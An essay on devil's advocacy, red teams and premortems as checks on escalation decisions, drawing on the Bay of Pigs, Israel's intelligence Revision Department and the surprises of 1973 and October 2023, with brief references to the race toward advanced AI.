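# Devil's advocates, red teams and premortems as checks on escalation decisions, from war to the AI race

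## How confident groups misjudge escalation, and what a challenge procedure is meant to change

Devil's advocates, red teams and premortems are ways of getting an organisation to argue against its own plans and beliefs before it acts on them. Governments adopted several of these methods after wars and surprise attacks that their leaders had confidently misjudged. The methods matter most for escalation decisions, which are choices to start, widen or speed up a contest in which failure would do great harm. A president who approves an invasion makes such a decision, as does a government or company that believes it can safely speed up its work on advanced AI and does so because a rival is doing the same.

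Much of the thinking on the subject goes back to the decision to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, an escalation that went badly wrong and was thoroughly documented. In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy let the CIA land a brigade of Cuban exiles on Cuba's south coast to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated it within three days. The people who approved the plan were experienced and clever, and they had met about it for weeks.

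### Being too sure

Overconfidence means being more certain of a belief than one's record or evidence supports, as when a general is sure of victory before every battle but wins half of them. Researchers detect it by checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which they gave a 70 percent chance of rain. A single forecast can't show whether someone is well calibrated, because a general who gave himself a 70 percent chance of winning and lost may just have been unlucky.

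Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chances that statements were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated 90 percent likely to be true were true 57 percent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

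Friedman scored each person with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (counting true as 1 and false as 0), so lower is better. An answer of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, while 50 percent always scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280. Most of them would have done better by answering 50 percent to every question, because their excess certainty cancelled out the benefit of being reasonably good at telling which statements were more likely than others.

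These were quick survey answers, and officials presumably work harder on a real war plan. Officials aren't always overconfident, either. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were underconfident. But first impressions tend to anchor later analysis, and leaders often decide on little more than intuition. When Friedman put a question to half the officials and its opposite to the other half, the average probabilities added up to 110 percent. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false, and that would include the claim that a plan will work.

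Desirability bias is the narrower tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it, as when a couple expects sunshine on their wedding day. It is surprisingly hard to prove because, as Krizan and Windschitl (2009) point out in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, ignorance or bad reasoning can produce the same optimistic forecasts. They found only 30 experiments that had varied how much people wanted an outcome. In the classic version, people guess whether the next card from a deck will be a marked one, and they guess "marked" more often when a marked card pays. When people estimate a probability instead of making a yes-or-no guess, the effect disappears in games of chance. Krizan and Windschitl suspect that desire mostly influences guesses that were already arbitrary. A later paper, *Not by desire alone*, reports that newer demonstrations have eased doubts about whether the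 bias exists. If the guessing account is right, desire should distort judgment most where evidence is thinnest, as it may be in a contest without precedent.

Krizan and Windschitl restrict the term to outcomes a person can't influence. Leaders can influence how their plans turn out, which introduces a different distortion. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) describes an "illusion of control", in which each side in a competition believes that the result depends mostly on its own actions, even when it depends just as much on the other side's. The paper connects this kind of optimism to war. If two countries each give themselves a 70 percent chance of winning, at least one of them is wrong, and both may prefer fighting to a settlement. In an experimental war game the paper cites, players who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to have overrated themselves, although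 the effect was statistically significant only among men.

A challenge should improve calibration, which sometimes means raising confidence. Doubt is not good in itself. An underconfident government passes up real opportunities, and the modelling study *Fortune Favours the Bold* found circumstances in which overconfidence gives states an advantage in war.

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. Persistence counts as escalation of commitment only if the evidence favors stopping. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, give the example of senior bank managers who hold on to problem loans they approved themselves; banks become more willing to let go of such loans when the executives change. Seventeen days before the Bay of Pigs landing, Under Secretary of State Chester Bowles noted in his *Memorandum From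 the Under Secretary of State* (1961) how much time, money and emotion had gone into the operation, and warned against proceeding "simply because we are wound up and cannot stop".

### Groupthink

One person could make any of the errors described so far alone. The Yale psychologist Irving Janis, in *Groupthink*, thought that individual psychology could not fully explain the Bay of Pigs, and he examined records of that decision and of decisions about Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and Vietnam. He used "groupthink" to describe how members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they fail to assess the alternatives realistically. Even without threats, members absorb the group's norms and soften their criticism of its ideas, including in their private thoughts.

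Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. The group feels invulnerable, explains away warnings, takes its own morality for granted and thinks of its enemies as evil, weak or stupid. Members pressure anyone who voices doubt and keep quiet about their own doubts, so everyone mistakes silence for agreement. Some members become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader. Before the Bay of Pigs landing, for example, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, took one sceptic aside at a birthday party and told him to stop pushing, as the president had made up his mind.

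The best remembered of Janis's nine remedies is that whenever the group weighs policy alternatives, at least one member should play devil's advocate and challenge the majority's case as a good lawyer would. He also recommended that leaders withhold their preferences at the start, that separate groups work on the same question, and that the group hold a "second-chance" meeting for remaining doubts.

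Janis's diagnosis is open to question because he started from known fiascos and looked for what the groups had in common, which makes it easy to find symptoms. He also compared them with two successes. In one of these, the Cuban missile crisis, nearly the same people who had approved the Bay of Pigs did well a year and a half later under different procedures, but that is only one comparison. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) raises a harder problem. In its three large experiments, groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour conflict. Diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones, and having a leader made little difference. The experiments covered biases such as taking bigger risks to avoid a loss, and did not test overconfidence as such. But they suggest that a group can be wrong without any pressure to conform, because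 its members share the same mistake, and getting people to speak up won't help much with that.

### Three procedures

A devil's advocate is a person or office assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. The name comes from the Catholic Church's procedure for declaring saints. According to Catholic Answers' *Devil's Advocate*, an official had to set out in writing all possible arguments against the candidate.

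A red team is a group told to attack a plan or assessment, often by playing the adversary. Its members look for weaknesses that a real opponent would exploit.

In a premortem, planners assume that their plan has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein presented it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) as a way to make it safe for people to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves.

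### Wrong about the enemy, or wrong about oneself

Two quite different mistakes can lead to disaster, and they need different remedies.

One error is complacency about what an adversary will do. Shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the intelligence chief of Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the US fleet there, told him that the navy had lost radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers. Kimmel joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, the headland near Honolulu. As Janis tells it, the carriers were on their way to attack him. Correcting this kind of error requires more suspicion of the adversary. Janis proposed a separate remedy for it, a long session on rivals' warning signals and alternative scenarios of their intentions.

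The other mistake is overconfidence about what one's own plan will achieve. A planning paper of 16 March 1961, now in the National Archives, estimated that a well-armed landing force would win the active support of 25 percent of Cubans. Yet CIA analysts had repeatedly said that Castro had massive popular support, according to a case study by Bates and Rosenbloom. Someone had to ask what the estimate was based on and what would happen to the landing force if it was wrong, because more suspicion of Castro would not have corrected it.

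The two errors can overlap. Kennedy's advisers also underestimated Castro's air force, which was both a misjudgment of the enemy and a flaw in the plan. The errors are still worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can make the other worse. Kahneman and Renshon argue that leaders tend to see too much hostility in a rival's behaviour and overestimate their own chances. Someone who tells such leaders that the enemy is more dangerous than they think may be right, but may also give them another reason to hurry.

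The best-known government remedies were designed to counter complacency. Israel's military intelligence, for example, set up its devil's advocate office after failing to foresee the war of October 1973. A group's belief that it can race to advanced AI safely, however, is mainly a belief about itself: that its safeguards will work, that its staff will notice trouble, and that it will be able and willing to stop. Even excellent red team work showing how close a rival was to catching up would not challenge that belief.

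### From an objection to a different decision

For a challenge to do any good, four things have to happen in order:

1. Someone produces an objection worth hearing.
2. The objection reaches the person who decides.
3. It changes how confident that person is.
4. The decision changes.

The chain broke in several places before the Bay of Pigs invasion, although officials had raised good objections. Bowles gave the invasion no better than a one-in-three chance of success. Arthur Schlesinger, in a *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant*, told Kennedy that the world would blame the United States however well it disguised the operation. In January the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, had reported that the CIA's plan as it then stood did not assure success.

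According to Janis, Secretary of State Dean Rusk never passed on to the group the objections in the memorandum Bowles had addressed to him. The Joint Chiefs' views did reach Kennedy, but in February they gave an earlier version of the plan a "fair chance" of ultimate success, provided Cubans rallied to it, a phrase too vague to check against a number. The later official inquiry, described in the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, concluded that the Chiefs had seemed to approve the final plan despite their reservations.

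The information Kennedy received did not always change his mind, or not for long. He had taken comfort in the idea that the exiles could escape and fight on as guerrillas if the landing failed. On 29 March he asked whether this was still possible from the new landing site. Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, told him that it was not and that the whole force would have to be withdrawn. Yet the inquiry found that belief in the guerrilla fallback had greatly influenced Kennedy and his senior officials when they approved the invasion. On 13 April a Marine colonel who had helped prepare the brigade praised it highly in a telegram that largely settled Kennedy's remaining doubts.

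When doubts did have an effect, they changed the plan, possibly for the worse, but not the decision to invade. Kennedy disliked how openly the original plan involved the United States, so he sent it back in March. Within days the CIA produced a plan for a quieter landing at a more remote spot, though the Joint Chiefs thought the original site had offered better prospects.

A challenge procedure may produce objections without changing confidence, or change confidence without changing the decision, so each effect needs its own evidence. If a premortem turns up twenty reasons why a project might fail, that shows only that it produced objections. Friedman had a random subset of the officials in his study spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not read it (lower is better), almost entirely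 because they claimed less certainty. That is good evidence that a brief intervention can change confidence, at least for the length of a survey. It can't show whether a minister who had read the same page would call off an operation, because the officials were not deciding whether to proceed with one.

The Church's procedure tied objections to the final decision more closely than most of its imitators do. According to Molinari's encyclopedia entry *Devil's Advocate*, supporters of a candidate for sainthood had to answer the official's objections, and several promising cases ended because they could not. Pope John Paul II removed the adversarial role in 1983. The devil's advocate whom Janis recommended has the same duty to object, but none of his nine remedies requires the group to stop if it cannot answer.

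## A standing devil's advocate office: Israel since 1974

By 5 October 1973 Egypt and Syria had massed their armies along their front lines with Israel, but Aman, the military intelligence directorate of the Israel Defense Forces, rated the chance of war as low. Both countries attacked the next afternoon, on Yom Kippur. Israel depended on reservists who needed a day or two to reach the front, so failing to predict an attack was among the worst mistakes its intelligence officers could make. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

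### What went wrong in 1973

Aman's forecast rested on two assumptions, which Israelis later called "the Conception": that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The assumptions came from good information about what Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had once thought he needed. But in late 1972 Sadat settled for a smaller war that he could fight with the weapons he had, and Aman's senior analysts did not revise their assumptions. Because they assumed Egypt wasn't ready, they could interpret the tank columns heading for the Suez Canal as part of an exercise.

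Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer at Southern Command, which faced Egypt, read the signs differently. On 1 October he wrote that the exercise might be cover for an attack, and two days later he made a similar case in a second paper. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, left the argument out of what he sent up to headquarters, so it never reached anyone who could act on it. Aman's director, Eli Zeira, heard about it only months after the war.

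In *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (2003), the historian Uri Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski put most of the blame on a few powerful people rather than on groupthink. Many officers in Aman thought war was likely, so there was dissent within the organisation. Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski argued that some powerful people, above all Zeira and the head of the Egyptian branch, Yona Bandman, had an unusually strong need for definite answers and shut out doubts. Bar-Joseph has also accused Zeira of letting his superiors believe that secret listening devices in Egypt were switched on and had picked up nothing alarming, when they were off. Zeira contested this account.

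If Bar-Joseph is right, a devil's advocate is a weak remedy for what happened. Even a skilled one can't correct a minister's false belief about the listening devices without knowing it is false, and arguing with a director who has stopped listening won't do much either. Another route to the government would help.

### Breaking Aman's monopoly

The official inquiry proposed something close to that. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* records that the government set up the commission on 21 November 1973, under Chief Justice Shimon Agranat, to examine the intelligence received before the war and how officials had interpreted it. At the time, Aman was in effect the only body that assessed intelligence for the government. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, collected intelligence but had no real research arm. The commission recommended giving it one, strengthening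 research at the Foreign Ministry, and appointing an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, which would give ministers more than one interpretation of the same evidence.

Israel carried out only part of this plan. The Mossad and the Foreign Ministry got their research units, but the adviser's post never became established and Aman kept responsibility for the national estimate. In 1999 the State Comptroller reviewed relations among the intelligence research bodies and found that nobody had properly defined who was responsible for what. Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, still called Aman the country's main intelligence agency. Kuperwasser, who had run its research division, added that it had recently begun recommending policy as well. After another surprise attack, *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) reopened the question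 the commission had tried to settle.

Breaking a monopoly means taking power away from someone. Creating a critic inside the monopoly is much easier, and Aman did that too. (The United States made its own attempt after the same war, as *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* relates.)

### How the Revision Department works

The Revision Department is Aman's internal critic. It is also known as the Control Department, the Devil's Advocate Unit or Ipcha Mistabra, a Talmudic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite stands to reason". Its mandate, dating from 1975, was to re-examine the research division's assessments and argue for other interpretations. It had two officers then and still had two, a colonel and his deputy, when the Arab uprisings of 2011 began. The research division was many times larger.

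The department at first belonged to the research division whose work it criticised. In 1983 it moved out and began reporting directly to Aman's director. Amos Gilboa, a former head of Aman's research, listed the rights it later acquired. The department chooses its own subjects and may see raw intelligence as well as the finished reports that analysts write from it. Nobody else may edit its papers, which circulate to national leaders as well as within Aman.

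These rights can be read as responses to the failures of 1973. A rule against editing would have protected Siman-Tov's argument from Gedalia, and direct circulation would have got it past headquarters. The rights thoroughly cover the first two steps of a useful challenge, producing an objection and delivering it. They do much less about the later steps, because no one who receives a paper has to change an assessment or even reply.

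Aman's director Amos Yadlin tried to fix the last of these problems in 2008. When the department issued a formal paper arguing the opposite of Aman's view, he required the research division to reply in writing and either the director or the head of research to chair a discussion. The procedure applied to only a few of the dozens of papers the department wrote each year.

Two other reforms let ordinary analysts challenge the official assessment. They could write an "Another Opinion" paper, and they could take a minority view to Aman's director, bypassing their immediate superiors. These channels carry authentic dissent, meaning disagreement by someone who holds the opposing view. In principle they would have suited Siman-Tov better than the Revision Department, since he already had the argument and lacked only a way to send it.

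### Four ways of disagreeing

The fullest account of the office is *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"), which David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov (not the lieutenant) and Doron Matza published with the Israeli army's press in 2023. It builds on an article by two of the department's officers, who distinguished four approaches. Suppose Aman believes that Hamas does not intend to start a round of fighting this summer.

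- A devil's advocate writes a complete case that Hamas does intend to start one, leaving out any evidence to the contrary.
- Under the "shadow" approach, the department goes through the same intelligence as the researchers and reports what it honestly concludes. If it agrees with them, the decision-maker can be more confident, and if it doesn't, everyone knows where to focus the discussion.
- Alternative thinking means asking a question the researchers haven't asked, in the hope of finding a blind spot. The answer may be neither the same as Aman's nor its opposite.
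- In peer review, the department offers no rival conclusion. It lists the strengths, weaknesses and unclear points of the argument in front of it.

The department has used all four, so "devil's advocate office" is a slightly misleading name for it. Much of its best-known work was authentic dissent by its officers. One former department head, Yossi Ben-Ari, shut himself in a room for about a month, looking for evidence to support the claim by Aman's leadership that the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat had ordered the uprising of 2000. He reported that he had found none.

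All of the approaches require someone to work out exactly what Aman thinks, which can be hard. Sternberg and colleagues give the example of an assessment that "the likelihood of war has risen" because of a risk of miscalculation. Readers can't tell from this whether the likelihood is now high or low. The analysts can say they were right whether or not war breaks out, since their warning may have made Israel more careful. The phrase is as vague as the "fair chance" that the Joint Chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs plan, so nobody can write a useful rebuttal of it.

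The department also has to decide how confrontational to be with the researchers. It can get attention by collecting tips informally and publishing without notice. But its two officers can't follow the whole Middle East, so they depend on the researchers for information. If they embarrass the researchers too often, they stop being invited to meetings and the department's papers get worse. If they work jointly with the researchers and show them drafts, the criticism feels less personal, and some of it may enter the official view. But the researchers are the stronger side, and they may influence the department more than it influences them. Sternberg and colleagues recommend a middle course, though they can't say exactly where it lies.

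Later, under Aman's director Tamir Hayman, the department became a civilian body. This was one of several reorganisations in five decades, and Kobi Michael, who reviewed the book for INSS, an Israeli security think tank, notes that they partly reflected how much each director valued the office. The book finds that the department was most effective when the director trusted its head. This is worrying because the office exists partly to protect the country from a director like Zeira, and it will have the least influence with the directors who most need it.

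### The record

Most of what is public about the department's successes comes from sympathetic sources. Sternberg and colleagues interviewed mainly former department heads and senior Aman officers, and Aman's director wrote an introduction to their book. Three veterans of the department, Shmuel Even, Shlomo Kashi and Victor Israel, wrote or helped to write its case histories, and they warn readers that their account is one-sided.

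The department's admirers most often cite Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in May 2000. Israeli troops held a strip of southern Lebanon and were steadily losing men there to Hezbollah, the Shia militia backed by Iran and Syria. Aman believed that if Israel left without Syria's agreement, attacks would increase and move into Israel itself. On 27 March 1998 the department, then under Even, predicted in a formal paper that attacks would instead fall significantly, at least for the next few years. Even reasoned that Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon had sought an Israeli withdrawal for years and would not risk bringing the army back. He also expected Syria to fear retaliation on its own territory. In May 1999 the department predicted in a second paper that Hezbollah would not act against the northern border at all.

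Aman's leaders discussed the papers properly and rejected them. After the withdrawal, attacks along the border fell, and most of the remaining attacks were in one small disputed area. But Hezbollah abducted soldiers there in October 2000, and another abduction in July 2006 started a war. The 1998 forecast therefore held up well, but the 1999 one was too strong.

The reasons behind the forecasts are harder to judge. Kashi, who took over the department in November 1999, also expected a quieter border, but for nearly the opposite reason from Even. He thought Hezbollah secretly wanted Israel to stay, because without an occupier to fight it would lose its purpose in the eyes of the Lebanese. Even's argument was that Hezbollah wanted Israel out and would protect its victory. The drop in attacks fits both explanations, so the department's correct prediction doesn't show that it understood Hezbollah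 better than Aman did, though it may have.

Ehud Barak, who became prime minister in 1999, ordered the withdrawal, and his aides reported that the department's papers were welcome in his office and helped him in discussions. But Barak had already resolved to be out by July 2000, with or without a Syrian deal, so the papers gave him arguments for a decision he had already made. That was a legitimate use, but a leader who wanted a reckless war could use a dissenting paper in the same way. The papers had little effect within Aman. By May 2000 its analysts thought Hezbollah was trying to provoke an escalation that would make it harder for Israel to leave, which was close to Kashi's view, but they never adopted the department's forecast.

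In Lebanon, the office also urged an alarmed organisation to be less suspicious of an enemy, though its origins might have led one to expect it mainly to raise alarms.

The second case is the Palestinian election of January 2006. Aman expected Fatah, the ruling party, to stay ahead of the Islamist movement Hamas. Defenders of the department say it warned that Hamas could win, and Hamas took 74 of the 132 seats. There is little public evidence that the warning influenced anyone. The Israeli government let the vote go ahead, including in East Jerusalem, and the result surprised it.

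The third case shows most clearly how a good objection can have no effect. In April 2003 (some accounts give another date), Kashi was teaching a course for naval intelligence officers, who asked him to demonstrate his method on the question of whether Hezbollah had weapons that could threaten Israeli warships. The standard view was that it had nothing better than artillery. Kashi asked whether Iran made suitable missiles, whether it would refuse to supply them, and whether Hezbollah would turn them down. Iran did make them, and it had already given Hezbollah long-range rockets and attack drones. The class laughed at the third question. Kashi concluded that either the collectors had missed the missiles or the analysts had misunderstood reports they already had.

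Kashi searched the databases and found several reports that Hezbollah had shore-to-ship missiles, some of them pointing to the C-802, a long-range type. The next day he wrote to the navy's intelligence researchers, with copies to Aman's research offices. The navy drafted a reply in July 2003 but never sent it. In it, the navy said it knew of the reports, and that it made no sense for Iran to give such a sophisticated missile to a terrorist organisation. Kashi put the matter in a file of unsolved questions and checked it every month, but did not write to the navy again.

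On the morning of 14 July 2006, two days into the war with Hezbollah, the head of naval intelligence asked his staff whether Hezbollah could threaten the navy's ships. Nearly all of them said no. One lieutenant colonel said Hezbollah had anti-ship missiles, but he had only a gut feeling to go on. That evening a C-802 anti-ship missile hit the missile ship *Hanit* off Beirut and killed four of the crew. The navy's investigators at first blamed a lack of intelligence. Kashi heard of the inquiry by chance, three months after the attack, and asked to attend. When he described his letter, the chief of staff accepted his point and the investigators had to redo their work.

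Kashi could choose his subject freely, read raw intelligence and send his letter unedited, and he used all three well. The letter reached the right office, but he had no way to make that office reply or take a simple precaution while it decided. Even and colleagues ask whether the department should have followed up. It probably should have, although a department with two officers can't follow up on every letter for three years.

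### Should anyone count the hits?

Even and colleagues think the office shouldn't be judged by counting its right and wrong calls. If it were regularly more accurate than the research division, they say, it should replace the division. In their view, its purpose is to make researchers and commanders more careful and more open to argument, and it needs to be right only a few times to justify its small cost. Sternberg and colleagues conclude their book similarly, writing that the office succeeds when it "encourages competition over the interpretation" (quoted in the INSS review).

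They are right to distrust the department's successes, because an office that contradicted every forecast would be right every time Aman was wrong, without knowing anything that Aman didn't. The department wrote dozens of papers a year for decades, and without a published tally of the ones that turned out badly, a few famous successes are weak evidence of good judgment. It also made clear mistakes. In November 2006 it thought Syria's secret nuclear work was at an early stage, when Syria was well on the way to finishing a reactor in its eastern desert. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007.

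The defenders' test is weak because almost any outcome can pass it. They can call the department valuable when it is right and say it stimulated debate when it is wrong. But openness has observable effects, and the defenders' own evidence includes some of them.

If the department had made Aman more open, analysts would probably have used their right to dissent. Even and colleagues report that hardly anyone in the research division did so before the withdrawal from Lebanon. The only personal dissents they found were papers that Kashi had written in earlier posts and one opposing paper that a branch of the division commissioned from a captain in early 2000. They also heard no open support for the department from working-level analysts.

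Aman did not always follow its own rule about replies. At the request of Yadlin, the director who had written the rule, the department wrote a formal paper in August 2010 on who would succeed Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak. In it, the department argued that the security establishment did not want an arranged succession, and that public anger was simmering and likely to erupt around the time of Mubarak's death. The 2008 procedure required a written reply from the research division and a discussion, but the division circulated no reply and the discussion never took place. The officer in charge of the division's southern section did invite the department to present its case on 17 January 2011, eight days before the revolution began. Asked there for their own opinion, the department's officers said that an orderly succession was still likely, but that the division underestimated the risk of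 mass protest.

That presentation is a small point in the defenders' favour, because an officer with no obligation to listen chose to. The department's forecast in Syria's civil war is another. In June 2011 the research division judged that President Bashar al-Assad would probably fall, while the department consistently expected him to survive. A year later the division dropped its prediction and listed five scenarios without probabilities. Assad lasted until December 2024. Even and colleagues concede that the department was not necessarily right for the right reasons, since Russia and Iran intervened to save him. It's also hard to know whether the division changed its mind because of the department or because Assad was still in power.

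The defenders' strongest evidence is the discovery of the Syrian reactor, though the department itself had little part in it. In January 2006 a major in Aman's technology section, whom the book calls Y., circulated a paper suggesting that Syria was building a reactor near Deir ez-Zor. He had little solid evidence and worried that he would look ridiculous, so he titled the paper "outside the box" and presented it, he later said, as a sort of devil's advocate exercise. Three decades of such papers had created a recognised form in which an officer could say something outlandish without risking his reputation, a kind of benefit that wouldn't appear in a count of the department's successes.

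It gave Y. only partial protection. Another section of the research division mocked the theory in a presentation whose title asked whether it had all been a dream. Weeks before the decisive proof arrived, an outside expert told Y. in front of his colleagues that he was hallucinating. Y.'s commander supported him steadily, and without that support the theory might have been abandoned.

The paper also recommended searching imagery of the area for suspicious buildings near the river. Analysts could do this without believing the theory, and by July 2006 they had identified the right building.

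## From warning to decision: Israel in September 2023

Early on 7 October 2023, a Saturday and a Jewish holiday, several thousand Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza into Israel in more than a hundred places. They killed about 1,200 people and abducted about 250. Israel's leaders had been confident that Hamas did not want a war. The head of the Revision Department says he told them four times in the weeks before the attack that Hamas would soon start a confrontation.

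### The warnings

The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit set out his argument in notes on 21 and 26 September, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He also gave a talk on it on the 26th at Aman's annual strategic assessment session, and the next day he repeated it in a weekly debate before Aman's director, Aharon Haliva. He recalled these efforts in a letter of 3 December 2023, which the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 later quoted, and wrote that the two notes went to "all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon".

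He challenged Aman's basic assessment that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. He argued that Hamas would act soon because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery.

The letter calls for some caution because its writer says he predicted the disaster but wrote the letter two months afterwards, and the broadcast quoted the letter, not the notes. But he gave dates and described a wide circulation, so many people could have contradicted him. In a later essay comparing the surprises of 1973 and 2023, Uri Bar-Joseph writes that, as far as is known, nobody of middle or senior rank challenged the belief that Israel had deterred Hamas. That is hard to reconcile with the letter, unless Bar-Joseph means only the research division and not its official critic.

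Even if the letter is accurate, the warnings as he describes them lacked a date, a method and a scale. "Soon" could mean a week or half a year, and "confrontation" could mean rocket fire, which was how Hamas had mostly fought Israel in May 2021. A general who believed every word might have moved rocket interceptors south and left the infantry where it was. In Channel 12's headline, the department head imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which suggests that he too expected something much smaller than an invasion.

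The department head was also unlucky in his timing. He sent his second note the day after Yom Kippur, when the army had just been through an alarm. On 19 September, intelligence officers in the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, circulated a report that Hamas units were practising raids and hostage-taking. According to *Bringing Politics Back In*, a study of the surprise, some officers in Southern Command thought a limited attack around the holiday, on 24 and 25 September, so likely that they recommended striking Hamas first. The army's leaders refused, but they sent more infantry battalions to the border and put the air force on alert. No attack came, and confidence in deterrence grew.

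One officer thought that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, had seen the preparations and decided to wait. If so, the alarm was justified and the reinforcements worked, but the next warning was harder to believe because no attack had come.

Others in Israeli intelligence had some of the details the department head lacked. In April 2022 Unit 8200, Aman's signals intelligence unit, obtained a Hamas attack plan that became known as Jericho Wall. It described a rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and automated machine guns on the fence, and gunmen arriving on paragliders and motorcycles to seize military posts and villages. Intelligence officers understood that Hamas meant to attack on a Saturday or a holiday, when fewer soldiers would be on guard.

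In July 2023 a sergeant in the unit, known publicly as V, warned that Hamas was rehearsing for a war. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, quote a lieutenant colonel's reply to V's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." They also credit V with an email, sent shortly before the attack, which insisted that the plan no longer existed only on paper. (*Bringing Politics Back In* credits the email to a lookout on the border.)

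V had described how Hamas might attack and on what scale, and the department head had identified a motive. Together, their warnings would have made a much stronger case than either did alone. Yet Hanauer and Connell report that in the week before the attack, intelligence briefers assured senior leaders that deterrence was holding and mentioned neither the plan nor the unit's assessments of Hamas's training.

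### Why the decisions did not change

Hanauer and Connell, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government, put part of the blame on weak analytic method. Aman's officers called Jericho Wall unrealistic, but they could have used a war game to test whether Hamas was capable of it. They could also have imagined a large attack, worked backwards to the signs that would come before it, and looked for those signs in Gaza. The people who were worried also expressed their concerns differently. Some sentries only reported what they had seen, while others predicted an invasion. American intelligence agencies tie their terms to percentages, so that "very likely" means a chance of roughly 80 percent. Hanauer and Connell think that without such a standard, senior officers found it easy to dismiss each report as alarmist.

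A devil's advocate could have done a lot about this. The Revision Department was free in principle to run the war game itself, but more staff would have helped, because it had only one civilian and a few reservists to cover every threat Israel faced.

The department could also have asked how Aman would know if it was wrong. As Aman grew surer that Hamas was not planning an invasion, it had moved people and equipment to other subjects. Unit 8200 had stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies, and only three junior staff remained in the department responsible for warning of an invasion. With so few people listening, the lack of warning signs was weak evidence that Hamas would not attack.

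Bar-Joseph thinks the main problem was a shortage of information. In 1973 Aman had good information and misread it, but in 2023, he argues, no source gave Israel concrete evidence that Hamas intended to carry out its plan. Kuperwasser, whose article describes the causes as a "perfect storm", writes that Israel had the information and misjudged what it meant. Both are probably right about different parts of the evidence, since Israel knew a lot about what Hamas was training to do and little about what its leaders had decided. A devil's advocate can't supply the information a missing agent would have provided, but can still point out that an organisation has become very confident about something it no longer watches closely.

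Refusal to listen is a harder problem, and there is plenty of evidence of it. Women conscripts who watched the border through cameras reported that people were studying the fence more and more often, and a senior commander threatened one of them with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense". Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that Shin Bet, the domestic security service, has acknowledged that it had Hamas's battle plans and other warnings and did not take them seriously. Hanauer and Connell doubt that any number of staff in the Revision Department would have persuaded unwilling leaders. This is hard to reconcile with their faith in better technique, because leaders who ignored a captured battle plan could also have ignored a war game based on it.

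Israeli leaders did respond to some warning signs. The army did nothing about the department's notes, but a few days earlier it had reinforced the border because officers feared a particular kind of raid on a particular holiday. In the early hours of 7 October, after Hamas members had switched on phones with Israeli SIM cards, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told Aman to re-examine its information on the assumption that it might be wrong about Hamas. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request by a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza. It came about three hours before the attack. These leaders seem to have responded to evidence of a specific time and action, even though they dismissed a general argument about Hamas's motives. If so, the department's warnings failed partly because they lacked those details, and not only because leaders were stubborn.

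The third explanation concerns the politicians. The government that took office in December 2022 depended on two far-right parties whose overriding aim was to expand settlement in the West Bank. According to *Bringing Politics Back In*, a quiet Hamas in Gaza suited this government because it kept the Palestinians divided, which made a Palestinian state less likely, and because it freed attention and money for the West Bank. Six days before the attack, the national security adviser called Hamas "very, very restrained".

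The head of Aman's research division wrote to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in March and again in July 2023 that the domestic dispute over the courts was making Israel look weak to its enemies. According to The Times of Israel's *Weeks before Oct. 7, IDF chief warned Netanyahu*, Halevi also wrote to him, about two and a half months before the attack, that deterrence was crumbling. Netanyahu called such warnings exaggerated and let it be known that he expected detailed information to support the next one. Heeding them would have meant dropping a law his coalition partners wanted. But Aman was also telling him that Hamas could be kept in check, and he had no reason to question that.

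This looks like desirability bias, and wishful thinking may well explain why ministers didn't test the belief. It explains less well where the belief came from. A former head of Aman's Palestinian department, whom Hanauer and Connell cite, recalls that politicians of all kinds, the army and Shin Bet commonly held it. Many of them did not share the coalition's aims.

A devil's advocate inside Aman can do very little about a prime minister's priorities. The department could send him its notes, but the army's most senior officer had already written to him without success. A government that questions its intelligence is not always protected either. In 1973 Prime Minister Golda Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, questioned the forecast repeatedly, but they took false reassurance from listening devices in Egypt that were switched off.

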